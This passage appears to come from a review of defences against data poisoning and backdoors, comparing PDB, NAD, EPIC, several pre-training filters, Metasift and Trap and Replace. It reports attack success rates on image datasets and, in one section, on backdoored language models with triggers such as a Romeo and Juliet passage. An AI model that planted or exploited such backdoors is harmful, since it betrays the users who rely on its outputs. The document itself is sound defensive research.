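The CIFAR-100 results come from Abad and colleagues, who averaged over five attacks and four types of network. PDB kept the success rate of simple patches and added patterns at 1% or less, so much of the average comes from other attacks, including Narcissus, a recent clean-label attack. The average success rate was 34–37% at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, and 21–22% at 5% and 20%. Narcissus may explain why PDB did worse at the lower rates. It poisons only one class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't be part of the averages at the higher rates. But those averages are still above 20%, so at least one other attack must have worked against PDB.

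PDB also reduced the networks' average accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, from about 80% without a defence to 71.6%. On ImageNet-1K, PDB failed completely, but the cause may have been computing time rather than weak protection, because Abad and colleagues list it among the defences that did not finish within ten hours.

They used the default settings from each defence's published code and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences. A defender could tune PDB for a new dataset, but wouldn't have the attacker's trigger to check whether the tuning had worked.

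The language-model results, from Lin and colleagues, vary greatly between triggers. On Mistral, PDB reduced the success rate of the one-word trigger to 3.6%, but a trigger made up of several lines from *Romeo and Juliet* still worked every time. On Qwen, that long trigger was the easiest to suppress, working 28% of the time, while a short phrase still worked 59% of the time.

PDB loses some of its advantages in text, which has no obvious equivalent of the stamp's out-of-range pixel values. The label shift also doesn't suit an attack that makes answers begin with "Aha". Lin and colleagues don't say what stamp they used or how many samples carried it, so a better version for text may be possible. They tested PDB as a competitor to their own method.

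Neither re-test repeats the original CIFAR-10 experiment, so neither contradicts it. But they show that a defender can't assume near-zero attack success rates on harder images, against newer attacks or in language models.

### Repairing a model with clean data

Both groups also tested neural attention distillation (NAD), which uses no synthetic poison. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on a small clean dataset, then trains the original model to match the copy's internal attention patterns. Like PDB, NAD needs trusted data, but the defender can apply it to a model that has already been trained and doesn't have to stamp inputs afterwards.

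In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, NAD performed about as well as PDB. With NAD, attack success rates averaged 20.5–33.2% and clean accuracy was 62–65%, compared with clean accuracy of 61–65% for PDB. NAD did much worse in language models, where Lin and colleagues found average attack success rates of 60% on Mistral, 55% on Llama and 89% on Qwen. PDB did better on all three, so planting a defensive trigger may still be better than this kind of repair for language models.

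Gao and colleagues compared NAD with their combined adversarial training, which needs no clean data. The same seven attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 7.8% of the time on average against NAD, about five points more than against the combined method. NAD's clean accuracy was 88.2%, almost seven points higher. A defender with some clean images can therefore use NAD to keep more accuracy, but with weaker protection. NAD did worst against a random patch, which succeeded 18.6% of the time.

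### Dropping isolated images

Yang and colleagues proposed EPIC, which removes suspicious images during training instead of adding poison. It relies on their finding that the poisons that make an attack succeed develop gradients unlike those of other images in their class. For example, a frog picture that pulls the network towards misclassifying an airplane develops a gradient unlike those of ordinary frog pictures, which tend to be similar to one another.

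The defender first trains normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data. EPIC then picks a set of representative images in each class and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It drops any representative with no other images assigned to it and repeats the process every two passes. On CIFAR-10, choosing 10% of the data as representatives gives 500 per class. The defender needs neither clean data nor a surrogate attack.

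EPIC was compared with the method of Geiping and colleagues on CIFAR-10 datasets poisoned by gradient matching. The success rates come from 100 datasets for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. The accuracy and time figures come from the tests at ε = 8, with 40 passes through the data.

| Defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 16 | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% | 92.5% | 15 min |
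| Synthetic poison, $s = 0.25$ | 4% | 35% | 91.5% | 1 h 53 min |
| Synthetic poison, $s = 0.5$ | 1% | 10% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| Synthetic poison, $s = 0.75$ | 0% | 0% | 88.0% | 2 h 26 min |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.7% | 10% | 90.9% | 22 min |
| EPIC, 20% representatives | 1.3% | 0% | 89.0% | 19 min |

The re-test supports the original claim that training on synthetic poison stops gradient matching. It also suggests that a defender who expects only small changes doesn't need a mixing ratio of 0.75. At ε = 8, with half of each batch poisoned, the attack succeeded once in 100 attempts, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher than at 0.75. The case for the higher ratio is stronger at ε = 16, where the attack succeeded twice in 20 attempts at a ratio of 0.5 and never at 0.75, although that difference could be chance.

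Neither defence offers a clearly better balance of protection and accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue for EPIC mainly on speed. EPIC adds only a few minutes to training because training on fewer images makes up for most of the time spent finding the isolated ones. At $s = 0.75$, training with synthetic poison takes almost ten times as long as undefended training. This is still a large slowdown, though smaller than the 16-fold increase that Geiping and colleagues measured on different hardware.

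EPIC's advantage was greater on Tiny ImageNet. Both methods stopped the attack on all ten datasets, but EPIC reached 57.5% accuracy in one hour, while synthetic poison reached 53.5% in seven hours. EPIC is also fast enough for the standard 200 passes, where it reduced gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 2.3% while keeping 92.5% accuracy.

However, the re-test used public poisoned datasets, whose creators had not prepared for either defence. Synthetic poison had already passed a smaller test against an attacker who had prepared for it. Yang and colleagues argue that preparing for EPIC would be difficult and could weaken the attack, but they did not test this. EPIC also worked less well against a hidden-trigger backdoor, which still succeeded 11.6% of the time.

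### Filtering before training

Many filters inspect the training data once and remove examples that look unusual. Spectral signatures identifies images that stand out along the main direction in which the features vary. Activation clustering groups images by the activations they produce in the network. Deep k-NN compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space.

Geiping and colleagues tested all three against Bullseye Polytope in a transfer-learning setting and against patch attacks with the noise and Firefox-logo triggers. The patch tests used patches cut from other images as the synthetic poison.

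| Defence | Transfer: attack success | Transfer: clean accuracy | Noise patch: attack success | Logo: attack success | Logo: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 68.6% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 79.7% | 86.8% | 80.4% |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Synthetic poison | 10% | 88.6% | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.2% |

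In transfer learning, the two best filters stopped every attack, took less than ten minutes and barely reduced accuracy. Training on synthetic poison took longer and reduced accuracy more. Two of 20 attacks succeeded against it, but the difference from the filters could be chance. This attack is easy for filters to detect because it moves hundreds of poisoned images close to a single target in feature space. Geiping and colleagues also set the filters using the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know.

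No filter clearly protected against patch triggers, probably in part because the 2,500 poisoned images made up half of their class and no longer looked unusual. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so they probably removed many useful clean images. Pasting in patches from other images protected much better against both triggers.

When a network trains from scratch, filters fall between these extremes. In tests by Yang and colleagues at ε = 8, filters reduced gradient matching's success rate from 25% to between 9% and 21%. The most protective filter, activation clustering, lowered accuracy to 84.2%, so EPIC and synthetic poison were both better choices in this setting.

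### Defences on larger datasets

In experiments by Abad and colleagues, Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of a poisoned dataset, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. It kept average attack success rates at or below 1.4% and clean accuracy at about 71%, while NAD reduced accuracy on the same images to almost zero. But on CIFAR-100, accuracy with Metasift fell to 9–13%, so success on a large dataset doesn't guarantee success on a smaller one.

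Trap and Replace trains the network so that the backdoor forms in a part the defender can easily replace. On CIFAR-100, it held average attack success rates to 17.5–26.7%, somewhat below PDB's, but its clean accuracy was only 48–55%. It was one of the few defences to weaken Narcissus without making the network useless, reducing the attack's success rate to about 22% with an accuracy of about 53%. On ImageNet-1K, its accuracy fell below 15%.
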